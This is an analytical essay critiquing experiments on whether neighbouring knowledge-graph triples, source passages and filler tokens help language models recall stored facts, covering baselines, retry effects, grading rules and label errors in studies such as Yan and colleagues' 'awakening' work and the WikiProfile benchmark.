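A model performs more computation when it has more tokens to process, so even a useless sentence might improve its answer. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that models could solve two hard algorithmic tasks with rows of dots in place of written reasoning, though only after special training. More recent models benefit without that training. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Greenblatt, 2025) found that strings of numbers raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on competition mathematics from 45% to 51% when the model had to answer immediately. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) cites a larger effect on three-hop questions, where 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34%.

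The standard control is filler text of the same length as the cue. Studies of reasoning traces use filler traces in the same way. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 17 kinds of filler. One model answered about 91% of multiplication problems correctly with no filler. Fibonacci numbers raised its accuracy by 1.5 points, while lists of animals or colours cut it to nearly zero because the model abandoned the required answer format. Almost any cue would look helpful compared with a list of animals, so a study needs several fillers. Even then, the study cannot rule out that related text supports more useful computation than dots or numbers do.

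Asking a question again with a cue also gives the model another attempt, which might succeed even without the cue. Many studies select questions that a model has failed, and some of those failures were due to chance. Yan and colleagues, for example, required three failures at randomly chosen temperatures.

Suppose success rates are spread uniformly between 0 and 1 across questions. For a question with success rate p, the probability of three failures is (1 − p)³, which averages 1/4 over all questions. The probability of three failures followed by a success is p(1 − p)³, which averages 1/20. Among questions that failed three times, the success rate on a fourth try without any cue is therefore (1/20) ÷ (1/4) = 20%. After n failures the rate is 1/(n + 2), so it takes 98 failures to reach 1%.

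Success rates probably vary between questions. If the model had no chance on half the questions and a 50% chance on each try for the rest, a fourth try after three failures would succeed only 5.6% of the time. This figure depends heavily on how the success rates are distributed, so researchers should measure it by asking the selected questions again without a cue. With greedy decoding, they would have to vary the wording, because an identical prompt would normally return the same answer.

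Some papers report H, the share of questions solved at least once in ten uncued tries, but not a fresh single-try rate. If the tries are independent, a question with probability p of being solved in one try has a probability between p and 10p of being solved at least once in ten. Averaging over questions puts the single-try rate between H/10 and H. It is close to H/10 if every question has a small chance of success, and equal to H if the model always solves some questions and never solves the others.

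Yan and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B had an uncued H of 30.7% on a set of questions it had already failed three times. If the ten answers were independent, a single uncued try would succeed between 3.1% and 30.7% of the time. So a cue that led to correct answers on 20% of these questions might have helped a great deal or not at all.

Prompts with a cue often come with a new instruction, such as "Use the context below", which can make a model more likely to attempt an answer. Joren and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84% of questions without retrieved text and 52% with it. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the share fell from 100% to 19%. A model that attempts more questions will get more right, even if the text doesn't help it recall anything. To control for this, researchers can keep the instruction and replace the cue with filler or irrelevant text. That may overcorrect,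 since a model told to use a useless passage may decline to answer a question it would otherwise have got right.

Finally, the grading may favour cued answers. Yan and colleagues count a response as correct if it contains the right answer, so a response that lists Hale, Voss and Calloway would pass if any one of them is right. If cues lead to longer responses, they will raise scores under this rule. Requiring an exact match prevents this but rejects valid variants such as "R. Calloway", and a cue that shows the expected format can then raise the score without improving recall. Sok and colleagues used a language model to grade responses, and its grades agreed with labels they had checked on 93% of a sample. The model's most common mistake was to reject correct cued answers, which would make the benefit of cues look smaller. The gains also appeared under two automatic measures of word overlap.

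### The ideal test

The best test would combine these controls. Researchers would measure how much more a cue helps than filler text on facts the model stores, then subtract the same difference for facts the model cannot have seen. The figures below are invented.

| | Accuracy with filler | Accuracy with cue | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts the model stores | 12% | 30% | 18 points |
| Facts it cannot have seen | 3% | 9% | 6 points |

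The difference between the gains is 12 points. Narrowing the candidates can help with both kinds of fact, but a cue can only help a model recall facts it stores. The 6-point gain on unseen facts is therefore an estimate of how much leakage, inference and narrowing contribute.

The comparison with filler is needed because extra computation may help the model recall stored facts but not answer questions about unseen ones. Suppose the model scores 8% on stored facts and 3% on unseen facts when given only the bare question. Using those scores as the baseline would give an effect of (30 − 8) − (9 − 3) = 16 points, 4 of which would come from the extra tokens. Comparing only the cued scores would overstate the effect even more. The difference would be 30 − 9 = 21 points, but 9 of those would be present without the cue because the model already answers more of the stored facts.

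Economists call this a difference-in-differences design. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, use it to estimate how much training on a text improves a model's ability to predict that text. They measure how much performance on the text changes after training, then subtract the change on texts left out of training. They assume that performance on both would have changed by the same amount if the model had not trained on the text. Applied to cues, the design assumes that they would help equally with both groups of facts if the model stored neither.

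That assumption is more plausible if the two groups have similar questions, equally informative cues and equally guessable answers. Even then, simple subtraction gives a slightly low estimate, because a model only needs to guess when it fails to recall. If the success rate on unseen facts is the success rate of guessing, the model in the table recalls 9% of stored facts with filler and 23% with the cue, an improvement of 14 points instead of 12.

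Choosing unseen facts is the hardest part. Researchers can be sure a model has not stored a fact they have just invented, but the invention may be obvious. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) distinguishes questions about places such as "Karvistan", whose names sound made up, from questions about the "Treaty of Valmora", which could be real. A model that recognises an invented name may decline to answer with or without a cue, and researchers would then underestimate how often it guesses.

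*Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (2026) partly controls for inference from an item's form and implied category by pairing each real item with an invented one that is similar in both. The model, playing a person who knew little about the items, still gave the real ones a higher average rating (3.89) than the invented ones (3.37). According to the paper, this difference does not cleanly separate stored knowledge from inferences based on an item's form.

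Invented facts also need realistic answers. If the designer of an invented library has an invented name, the model will almost never guess it, and the test cannot measure the effect of narrowing. Researchers could assign a real architect at random, but random assignments lack the patterns that make real facts guessable, such as an architect's tendency to work in one city. The model's weights also store no related facts about an invented building from which it could infer the answer.

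Testing a model on real facts from after its training ended avoids most of these problems. For tests of memorisation, Cooper similarly recommends running the whole procedure on books published after the model was trained. The control in the study Cooper criticises changed the text used for additional training but kept the same test book. It still gave a memorisation score of 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*. Cooper argues that this does not show how high the score would be for a book the model had never seen. A weaker alternative is to test the same facts on a model whose training data did not include them, though the two models may also differ in how well they guess.

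Later facts may have been public before the events they concern. For example, news reports may have announced an architect's appointment years before a library opened, so researchers need to check when the fact first became public, not just when the event took place. They also need to choose the stored facts without relying on the cue being tested, or the test becomes circular. They could use facts that the model has reliably produced in response to other prompts. If some of the chosen facts are not stored, the test will underestimate how much the cue helps recall.

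## Experiments with neighbouring facts from a knowledge graph

Yan and colleagues tested whether a model that cannot answer a question without added information can answer it correctly once the prompt contains a neighbouring triple. They call a success "awakening", provided the triple does not contain the answer. They also required that the model already hold the fact in the triple.

The second condition is meant to separate awakening from ordinary retrieval. If the model already stores the added fact, the prompt adds no new information, so a correct answer seems to show better use of what was already in the weights. That conclusion requires a reliable check for stored facts and prompts that differ only by the triple, and the experiment falls short on both. The paper also offers a mathematical argument about attention and tests with entities missing from the graph, but this experiment is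 its main evidence for awakening.

### How the experiment worked

Yan and colleagues used 1,000 multi-hop questions from ComplexWebQuestions and 3,000 from 2WikiMultiHop. ComplexWebQuestions draws on Freebase, a knowledge graph whose maintenance ended in 2016, and 2WikiMultiHop draws on Wikidata. Both collections supply a reasoning path for each question, the chain of triples that leads from the entity in the question to the answer.

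First, each model answered every question three times, at temperatures drawn at random between 0.1 and 1. The researchers kept the questions a model got wrong all three times and called them unanswerable for that model.

In step two, they collected triples from the graph within two links of the reasoning path. When several triples fitted the same pattern, a ranking program chose the one most similar to the bridging fact. They dropped any triple that contained the answer. They then presented each remaining triple to the model as a claim, asked whether it was true or false, and kept it only if the model replied "True" three times.

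In step three, they asked the question again with one of the surviving triples in the prompt. They recorded how often the first answer was right and how often at least one of ten answers was right. The main results for each model cover only questions for which all six main kinds of triple had survived, so that every kind was tested on the same questions. For Llama3.1-8B, this left 446 questions from ComplexWebQuestions and 815 from 2WikiMultiHop.

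### Eight kinds of triple

The paper's running example is the question "Team owner Tom Gores won the Championship in what year?" To answer it, a model must identify the basketball team Gores owns, the Detroit Pistons, and then the year that team won the championship. The table lists the eight kinds of triple for this question and, for each kind, the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B's first answers on ComplexWebQuestions.

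| Kind of triple | Example | First answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Bridging fact | Tom Gores, owns, Detroit Pistons | 39.2% |
| Another fact about the person | Tom Gores, organizations founded, Platinum Equity | 34.1% |
| A fact that ends at the person | Financier, people with this profession, Tom Gores | 22.9% |
| Entity type | Tom Gores, instance of, Sports Team Owner | 33.4% |
| Another fact about the team | Detroit Pistons, team mascot, Hooper | 37.0% |
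| A roundabout link from person to team | Tom Gores, type, Agent; Agent, instance, Detroit Pistons | 34.3% |
| First relation, other entities | Greenville Drive, owns, RB3 LLC | 16.4% |
| Second relation, other entities | US men's soccer team, championships, 2005 CONCACAF Gold Cup | 45.1% |

The figures of 22.9% and 45.1% come from extra tests on 371 and 359 questions, so they are not strictly comparable with the others.

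These triples differ widely in how much they reveal. The bridging fact completes the first step. The mascot fact and the roundabout link name the team without stating that Gores owns it, though a model given both names may well connect them. The entity type and the fact about Platinum Equity don't mention the team. In this example the entity type adds almost nothing, because the question already describes Gores as a team owner.

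Surprisingly, a triple that mentions neither Gores nor the Pistons scored highest, and one that completes half the task scored only 5.8 percentage points higher than one that nearly repeats the question.

### Results for other models

Yan and colleagues ran the test on five models with public weights, and on DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini through the companies' online services. The table compares three conditions for each model. The "no triple" columns show how often at least one of ten answers was right (at least one of five for DeepSeek-V3). The other columns show how often the first answer was right.

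| Model | ComplexWebQuestions: no triple, ten tries | Bridging fact, one try | Entity type, one try | 2WikiMultiHop: no triple, ten tries | Bridging fact, one try | Entity type, one try |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 30.7% | 39.2% | 33.4% | 13.3% | 3.7% | 4.7% |
| Llama3.1-70B | 19.5% | 33.3% | 33.1% | 16.2% | 5.9% | 4.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.5% | 25.2% | 28.6% | 4.8% | 2.8% | 1.0% |
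| Qwen2.5-32B | 9.0% | 37.1% | 35.5% | 4.3% | 5.3% | 3.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 8.9% | 25.9% | 24.8% | 3.9% | 4.9% | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.1% | 28.9% | 28.3% | 4.6% | 14.1% | 10.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 14.2% | 37.7% | 38.1% | 7.2% | 12.1% | 8.6% |

On ComplexWebQuestions, most kinds of triple led to a correct first answer on roughly 25% to 40% of the questions. But on 2WikiMultiHop, the rate for the five models with public weights was mostly between 2% and 9%, whichever of the six main kinds of triple they received.

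Each model was tested on the questions it had failed, so the rows do not give a fair comparison of model sizes. The paper compares sizes separately, on questions that every size had failed. On ComplexWebQuestions, accuracy with the bridging fact rose from 23.8% for Llama3.1-8B to 31.8% for the 70B version. In the Qwen2.5 family, it rose from 15.7% at 7B to 25.2% at 32B, then fell to 24.4% at 72B, a difference of one question out of 127. Yan and colleagues suggest that the largest model's additional layers may interfere.

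The smaller Llama scored 39.4% with the bridging fact on all 467 questions available for that triple, but only 23.8% on the 277 that the larger Llama had also failed. It must therefore have scored about 62% on the other 190, most of which the larger model had probably answered correctly at least once without a cue. The triple may have helped the smaller model recall widely known facts, or these may have been easy questions that it had first failed by chance.

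Models trained to reason at length did better. In one comparison where both models received the bridging fact, the ordinary 32B Qwen model scored 19.2%, and a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces scored 35.4%. Yan and colleagues conclude that thinking time strengthens awakening. But writing out a reasoning trace can also help a model that has received no triple, so we would also need to know how accurately both versions answer the same questions without the triple.

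### Could another try have done as well?

In the awakening experiment, every model scores 0.0% on its first answer without a triple, because the researchers had removed every question that the model got right in any of three tries. A model could still answer a remaining question correctly on a later try, as the ten-try scores without a triple show.

Without a triple, the success rate of a single new try must lie between a tenth of the ten-try rate and the full ten-try rate. For Llama3.1-8B on 2WikiMultiHop, that range is 1.3% to 13.3%. The model scored 3.7% with the bridging fact, which falls within that range, so the fact may have contributed nothing. The same is true of all six main kinds of triple for both Llama models and Qwen2.5-7B on 2WikiMultiHop.

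Retries cannot explain the results of Qwen2.5-72B on ComplexWebQuestions. Given a triple stating only the entity type, the model solved 67 of 270 questions (24.8%) in one try, while ten tries without the triple solved 24 (8.9%). Its uncued rate for a single try was therefore at most 8.9%, so the triple added at least 15.9 points. Llama3.1-8B scored 33.4% with the same triple, against an uncued upper limit of 30.7%, but this difference of 12 questions out of 446 is too small to be conclusive. With the bridging fact, it exceeded the limit by a safer margin of 8.5 points.

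This range assumes that the ten uncued answers were sampled independently with the same prompt and temperature. Yan and colleagues describe them only as the top ten predictions. If they came from a search that returns a ranked list, the range may not hold.

When models had ten tries both with and without a triple, adding one helped Llama3.1-8B little or not at all on 2WikiMultiHop. It found the answer to 13.3% of questions without a triple and to between 12.6% and 16.4% with one, depending on the kind of triple. Qwen2.5-72B improved from 3.9% to between 10.5% and 13.7% on the same dataset, and from 8.9% to 34.1% on ComplexWebQuestions when the triple gave the entity type. So for the stronger models, something about the prompt with the triple produced answers that repeated asking without it rarely did.

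### The instructions changed along with the triple

The first prompt asked for a short answer and ended with "Short Answer:", so the model had to answer immediately. The second prompt said that the added knowledge might not answer the question directly but might help the model "awake the knowledge in your parameters", and asked the model to combine it with what it had learned in training. This prompt ended after the question, so the model could work through the steps before answering.

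On a two-step question, that freedom could matter more than the triple, because a model that writes "Tom Gores owns the Detroit Pistons" before answering has supplied the bridging fact itself. The prompt's worked example ends in a short answer, and many models probably copied its form, but Yan and colleagues do not report the length of the responses.

The researchers did not test the second prompt with filler text, an irrelevant fact or a blank knowledge line, so the experiment cannot separate the instruction's effect from the triple's.

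The entity type can serve as a rough control because it often adds little information. On ComplexWebQuestions, the seven models scored between 3.4 points lower and 5.8 points higher with the bridging fact than with the entity type, and 0.8 points higher on average. If the triple's content produced most of the gain, a fact that completes half the task should have a much larger advantage. These figures suggest that most of the gain came from something the two conditions share, and the new instruction is a strong candidate.

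One result seems to count against this. Triples with the question's first relation but other entities, such as the one about Greenville Drive, came with the same instruction and scored only 7.6% to 18.5% on ComplexWebQuestions. Either the other triples helped or this kind did harm. Harm is plausible because the prompt's worked example gives the knowledge "Paris is the capital of France", asks for the capital of France and answers "Paris". A model could learn from this to copy the answer from the triple, and then copy a wrong name from a fact about someone else's team.

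Yan and colleagues instead think this kind of triple works better or worse depending on how the question words its relation, and wording varies more in ComplexWebQuestions. On 2WikiMultiHop, this kind of triple did about as well as the others. DeepSeek-V3 scored 15.4% there with a fact about other entities and 14.1% with the bridging fact. These scores are hard to reconcile with the idea that the gain came from a fact about the question's subject.

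The strangest results came from triples with the second relation. When the triple was about other entities, Llama3.1-8B scored 17.8% on the same 359 questions if it had the first relation and 45.1% if it had the second. Yan and colleagues infer that facts with similar meanings often sit in the same neurons, but accuracy scores cannot show where a network stores anything. A simpler explanation is that a triple such as "US men's soccer team, championships, 2005 CONCACAF Gold Cup" works as a completed example of the second step, showing the model what kind of answer to give and how to write it. Cao and colleagues found that completed examples helped BERT mainly in this way.

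The paper's tests on base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, also suggest that how a model handles the prompt matters. Given ten tries at each of 351 questions from 2WikiMultiHop, the base version of Llama3.1-70B found the right answer to 21.4% without a triple but only 5.7% with the bridging fact. The base versions of the Qwen models usually improved with that fact. If a neighbouring triple reliably activated stored facts, it should not have made a large base model so much worse.

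### Wrong labels and string matching

Accepting any response that contains the listed answer favours long responses and those that happen to use the database's wording. For example, *Reasoning on Graphs* (2023), a paper about a system that answers questions from knowledge graphs, includes a similar question about when the team with the mascot Lou Seal last won the World Series. The listed answer is "2014", but the path through the graph ends at an entity called "2014 World Series".

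If a question set listed only the entity's full name as correct, a model that replied "2014" would be marked wrong. It might then pass after seeing "2005 CONCACAF Gold Cup" because that triple shows an answer with both a year and the name of a competition. This could have happened in the awakening experiment, depending on its labels, and the risk is greatest for the triples that scored highest.

Some questions also have the wrong answer listed. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, had two annotators check each of 300 questions from ComplexWebQuestions, and they judged only 49.33% correct. One asks for the time zone of a place "where the time zone is Central Western", but its listed answers are forms of government, so a model that answers sensibly is marked wrong all three times.

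Keeping only the questions a model fails raises the proportion with such errors. Suppose half of 1,000 questions are flawed, and within three tries a model gets 60% of the sound ones right and 10% of the flawed ones. It then fails 200 sound questions and 450 flawed ones, so 69% of the "unanswerable" set is flawed. The actual share may be lower, because Yan and colleagues used only questions with complete reasoning paths.

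A model will usually fail to produce a nonsensical label whatever the prompt contains, so these errors can hide a real benefit of cues. Ambiguous and outdated questions can exaggerate the benefit. Zhang and colleagues cite "What does George Wilson do for a living?", from the collection on which ComplexWebQuestions builds. Several athletes and a character in *The Great Gatsby* share that name. With the triple "George Wilson, instance of, fictional character", the model could identify the right Wilson and give an answer it already knew. This may be one reason entity types did so well.

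Another question in that collection asks who is president of Peru "now" and lists Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016, as the answer. A model that names a later president is marked wrong, and a triple from an old database could lead it to answer Humala instead. Even the Tom Gores question has a problem with dates, because the Pistons won the championship in 1989, 1990 and 2004, but Gores did not buy the team until 2011.

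The audit did not cover 2WikiMultiHop, so it leaves open whether cleaner questions explain the much smaller gains there. Rerunning the experiment on hand-checked questions, with a grader that accepts different wordings, would show how much of the ComplexWebQuestions result remains.

### Did the model already hold the added fact?

After the prompt states that Gores owns the Pistons, the model only has to answer "In what year did the Detroit Pistons win the championship?" Barring a lucky guess, a correct answer is good evidence that the model stores the year. It does not show that the year was hard to recall, because the model may have failed the original question by not identifying the team.

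Asking the shorter question without a cue would distinguish these cases. If the model answers correctly, it could already recall the year and had failed to combine two facts. In that case, the neighbouring fact did not help the model recall an answer it could not otherwise produce.

Yan and colleagues would reply that the model had already shown that it held the bridging fact, but their evidence is a lenient true-or-false check. Every claim came from a knowledge graph and was therefore supposed to be true, so a model that always replies "True" would pass every time. The counts suggest that Llama3.1-8B came close to doing so. Before the researchers restricted the results to shared questions, exactly 467 questions from ComplexWebQuestions remained for each of five of the six main kinds of triple. A check that often rejected unfamiliar facts would be unlikely to leave the same number for owners,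 mascots and entity types. Adding false claims, such as "Tom Gores, owns, Chicago Bulls", would show how well the model distinguishes true claims from false ones.

The paper includes a stricter check, in which Llama3.1-8B had to answer a question based on the triple. This reduced the number of questions from 446 to 110 for the bridging fact and left 16 for the entity type.

The bridging fact still helped on those 110 questions. The model's first answer was correct on 33.6% of them with the triple in the prompt, while ten tries without it produced a correct answer to 20.0%. This is the paper's best evidence that repeating a fact in the prompt can help a model with a question it otherwise fails, even when a demanding test indicates that it already stores that fact. However, the new instruction and the grading could also explain the gain, and the model may only have needed help joining the two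 steps.

The strict check also helps test whether it matters that the model already holds the fact. Of the 446 questions, 81 appear to have passed both checks, and the bridging fact led to correct answers on 25 of them, or 31%. It led to correct answers on about 150 of the other 365, or 41%. If the triple worked by activating a fact that the model held firmly, it should have worked better on the 81, but there is no sign that it did. On many of the other questions, the triple may have supplied a fact that the model could not have produced itself, which would be ordinary retrieval.

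Triples that complete neither step are better evidence of recall. When given another fact about the person in the question, Qwen2.5-72B correctly answered 28.9% of the ComplexWebQuestions questions it had previously failed, well above the 8.9% limit for a retry. The triple did not contain the answer, so the model must have drawn on its weights or guessed. It very probably had some of the missing facts stored. The experiment does not show whether the neighbouring fact helped the model recall them or whether the new instruction alone would have done so. It also has no matching set of facts that the model could not have seen, so the number of lucky guesses is unknown.

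### A related experiment from 2026

Yan and colleagues posted their paper in August 2025, and no one appears to have published a replication or a detailed critique. The closest later experiment is in *From Storage to Access* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which does not cite the earlier paper but defines success in nearly the same way: a model fails with incomplete context, then succeeds when extra triples are added to that context.

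They retrieved up to ten triples from around the entities in each question and removed any that contained the answer. Their method differed from the earlier experiment's in two useful ways. First, they scored all the questions instead of only the failed ones, so they actually measured the baseline. Second, they had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was not shown the triples, judge whether a response meant the same as the listed answer, so a response could pass without matching the database's wording.

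In one test on 2WikiMultiHop, Ying and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B, without further training, write some linking triples before its final answer. It scored 24.2% with only the question and 27.6% when it also had the retrieved triples. This 3.4-point gain may include questions for which a retrieved triple completed one of the steps, and this test also lacked a filler condition. Still, a small gain on this collection fits the earlier results. Scores rose further when they trained the model to write more useful triples, reaching 33.1% with the same retrieved context.

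Another of their tests is relevant to the true-or-false check. They took correct triples that the trained model had written, hid one part of each, and asked untrained Qwen models of 7B to 72B to fill the gap. These models often recovered a missing subject or relation, but recovered a missing object less than 27% of the time. Some objects may have had several valid alternatives, which would make the score too low. Even so, recovering one part of a triple does not reliably show that a model can produce the rest. A model that labels "Tom Gores, owns, Detroit Pistons" as true may be unable to name the team when asked, in which case the triple gives it information it lacked.

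## Experiments with the passage a fact came from

The text a model learned a fact from should be a stronger cue than a neighbouring triple, because it matches what the model saw in training. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) used such text to estimate how many facts models store but fail to recall. It concluded that the leading models of 2025 had stored nearly all the facts in the test, and that most of their remaining errors were recall failures.

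The opening example is the question "Which band made its debut at a club called the Boardwalk?" The answer is Oasis. A model that names another band may never have stored the fact, or it may have stored it in a way that lets it answer "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" but not the reverse question.

### Two tests for each fact

Calderon and colleagues took their facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages. One fact concerns Love and Money, a Scottish band that three former members of Friends Again founded with the bassist Bobby Paterson. To test whether a model had encoded this fact, the researchers gave it the paragraph up to Paterson's name, so the text listed the other three founders and ended with "along with bassist". In one version of the test the model had to continue the text, and in the other it had to answer a question after the text that asked for the bassist's name.

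The researchers sampled eight responses to each version at a temperature of 1. A model passed a version if more than half of its responses were correct, not counting any that were too vague or evasive to grade. A fact counted as encoded if the model passed at least one of the two versions.

A fact counted as known only if the model passed four questions asked without the passage. Two direct questions asked for the bassist, and two reverse questions asked which band Paterson had formed with the three musicians. In each pair, one question was worded much like Wikipedia and the other was more conversational.

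The test for encoding is also a test of partially relevant context, because the passage is related to the question but does not state the answer. The researchers tried to choose passages from which a reader could not infer the answer. When a model fails a direct question but names Paterson after reading the passage, this is what Yan and colleagues call awakening. The same doubts apply, since the passage may have helped the model infer or guess the name rather than recall it.

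Calderon and colleagues built a benchmark called WikiProfile from 2,150 such facts. Each fact has ten questions: the two passage tests, the four questions without the passage, and multiple-choice versions of those four. The team tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI, with and without reasoning, and collected about 4.5 million responses. A language model graded the responses, and a second model agreed with 98.2% of its grades on a sample of 4,160.

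### What the models encoded and recalled

The researchers sorted each model's facts into five profiles. They ran all the passage tests without reasoning, so that a model could not work out the answer in steps. The table gives results for GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, and the largest and smallest versions of Gemma 3, a family of Google models with public weights.

| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | GPT-5 | Gemini-3-Pro | Gemma 3 (27B) | Gemma 3 (1B) |
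|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Without reasoning | 61.6% | 72.2% | 36.2% | 0.9% |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with reasoning | 21.5% | 14.9% | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 12.2% | 10.9% | 31.6% | 13.0% |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with reasoning | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Encoding failure | No | No | 4.0% | 1.6% | 23.1% | 85.2% |

GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26% to 34% when answering directly, and 11% to 12% even with reasoning. GPT-5.2 encoded slightly fewer (92.1%), but recall failures still made up more than 70% of its errors with reasoning.

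These rates apply to facts that the researchers chose partly because models were likely to have stored them. Wikipedia is a common source of training text, and the opening paragraphs of its articles contain relatively prominent facts. A model could encode 98% of WikiProfile and still lack most of the facts in local newspapers or company records.

In the Gemma family, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23% as models grew from 1 billion to 27 billion weights, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. Calderon and colleagues infer that increasing a model's size improves its storage of facts more than its recall. But a model that encodes more facts also has more facts it can fail to recall. Recall improved too, as the share of encoded facts that the models recalled directly rose from 6% in the smallest model to 47% in the largest.

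### Could a model infer the answer from the passage?

Half of the candidate passages had at least 100 words, which leaves plenty of room for hints. The researchers used Gemini-2.5-Pro to screen the passages. It first picked 33,709 possible answers from 10,000 Wikipedia pages, and three further checks kept 12,031 of them. Two of the checks tested whether the passage pointed to a single answer. The third was meant to reject any answer that could be guessed or inferred from common sense. For example, "Iran" should be rejected as the completion of a sentence about where the Strait of Hormuz lies, because the passage gave the strait's Persian name. A later check rejected 31.5% of the facts that reached it, for faults such as a guessable answer or one that might change over time.

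These requirements conflict because a passage has to narrow the answer to one person, place or number without making it guessable. The researchers gave the screening model an example of an acceptable passage about the Panathenaic Stadium in Athens, which fell out of use in antiquity. After its refurbishment, "it hosted the opening and closing ceremonies of the" first modern Olympics. A reader who knows that the first modern Olympics took place in Athens could complete that sentence without having read about the stadium. The researchers kept such examples out of the benchmark, but this one shows how much help their standard allowed a passage to give.

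The passage about Love and Money also identifies James Grant as the guitarist and Stuart Kerr as the drummer, so a model given the passage is unlikely to name either as the bassist. Without the passage, both are plausible wrong answers, which is why the multiple-choice version of the question includes them.

The researchers also checked some facts by hand, but only the 237 for which four leading models had all failed at least one question. They removed 43 of these, which made it less likely that a badly written question would look like a recall failure. When they checked another 50 facts that three of the four models had got wrong, they found only three errors, a much lower rate than in ComplexWebQuestions. But this review would not have covered a fact that every model could guess.

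The smallest Gemma encoded only 14.3% of the facts. It should have done better if most answers could be guessed from the passages, so this is some evidence against widespread guessing. The evidence is limited because a small model is also worse at inference and has fewer related facts to use. Calderon and colleagues also tried a much stricter threshold, under which a model had to answer at least one passage test correctly in every graded response. The leading models still encoded nearly all the facts. This makes lucky guesses an unlikely explanation, though a model that inferred the same correct answer every time would also pass.

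None of these checks uses facts the models could not have seen. The researchers could run the same procedure on pages about events after a model's training. If GPT-5 completed 10% of those passages correctly, for example, guessing and inference could account for only a small part of its 95%.

An easier check would be to compare how often models encode different kinds of answer. WikiProfile includes the area of a district in Pakistan (3,995 square kilometres) and the number of iPhone 11s sold by March 2022 (159.2 million). Almost no one could infer such figures from the surrounding text. If models encode them about as often as they encode names and places, inference is probably not inflating the total by much.

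### One of two against all four

The rules for encoding and knowing would produce a gap even if the passage made no difference. Suppose a model has an independent 90% chance of passing any question about a fact, with or without the passage. It would pass at least one of two questions for 1 − 0.1² = 99% of facts, but four out of four for only 0.9⁴ = 66%. By the paper's definitions, this model would encode almost every fact and fail to recall about a third of them.

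Random variation between responses could not have this effect, because the researchers sampled eight responses to each question. A model that gives the right answer 90% of the time will get more than half of eight responses right 99.5% of the time, and will pass four such questions 98% of the time. The rules can create a large gap only if a model does consistently well on some questions about a fact and consistently badly on others.

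Assuming independence exaggerates the problem, because a model that passes one question about a fact is more likely to pass the rest. If GPT-5's results were independent, an encoding rate of 95.3% would imply a 78% chance of passing each question. It would then pass all four questions for 38% of facts, but it actually did so for 62%.

Comparing the passage tests with the direct questions alone is fairer, since the two require the same answer. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, or about 79% of all facts. On this measure, the gap between encoding and recall is about 16 percentage points instead of 34.

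Even the smaller gap does not prove that the passage helped, because the model had to pass only one of two questions with the passage but both questions without it. Suppose the passage had no effect, GPT-5 had an 87% chance of passing any version of the question, and any two versions gave different results for 16% of facts. GPT-5 would then pass at least one of two versions for 95% of facts and both for 79%, which matches the observed results.

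The researchers tested whether wording mattered and found no significant difference between the two styles of question in any of 104 comparisons. But these tests compared overall pass rates, and two wordings can each have a pass rate of 87% while failing on different facts.

WikiProfile already contains the questions for a better test. One of its passage tests puts the passage before the direct question, so comparing pass rates with and without the passage would measure what it adds. Asking the same question after 100 words of filler text would show how much of any difference came from extra computation.

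The choice of rules affects how common recall failures appear more than whether they exist. A model that reliably names Paterson when given one prompt and reliably fails to when given another has probably stored the name, even if the passage did not contribute to its success. But GPT-5's 34% is the share of facts on which it failed at least one of four or more questions, so it will fail less often on a single direct question about an encoded fact.

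### Rare facts

Calderon and colleagues compared rare facts, from the least-viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages, with popular facts, from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of 5 points. It directly recalled 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded and 84.6% of the popular ones it had encoded, a gap of about 21 points. The gap was substantially wider for recall than for encoding in 10 of the 13 models.

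Calderon and colleagues argue that leading models store rare facts but have trouble recalling them. Earlier researchers had usually attributed poor performance on rare facts to a limit on how much a model can store.

The scoring rules also weaken this argument. Requiring a pass on only one of two tests almost hides differences near the top of the scale, while requiring a pass on all four questions magnifies them. If results were independent, Gemini-3-Pro's encoding rates would imply a 93% chance of passing each question about a popular fact and a 77% chance for a rare one. The model would then pass all four questions for about 75% of popular facts and 34% of rare ones. That gap of about 40 points is nearly twice the observed gap.

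The independence assumption is too strong here too, so the calculation does not show that the rules caused the gap. It does show that if rare facts are somewhat harder on every question, the gap can be narrow in encoding and wide in recall. Testing whether popularity affects recall in particular would require comparing the same question with and without its passage, for both rare and popular facts.

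### Reverse questions

Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of encoded facts and both reverse questions for 74%. A model has to pass two questions in each direction, so different scoring rules cannot explain the gap. Of the facts that counted as unknown without reasoning, the larger models failed 40% to 50% only in the reverse direction.

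Researchers call this pattern the reversal curse. A model trained on "A is B" often cannot answer a question that gives B and asks for A. One explanation is that the model learns a link from A to B but none from B to A. The passage tests cannot rule this out, because they only test recall of the second half of the fact. If a model completes the paragraph with "Bobby Paterson", we learn that it can recall the bassist from the band, but not whether it can recall the band from the bassist.

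Calderon and colleagues addressed this with the multiple-choice questions. Given four options, nine models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. The researchers conclude that the models store the link in both directions but have trouble recalling it in one.

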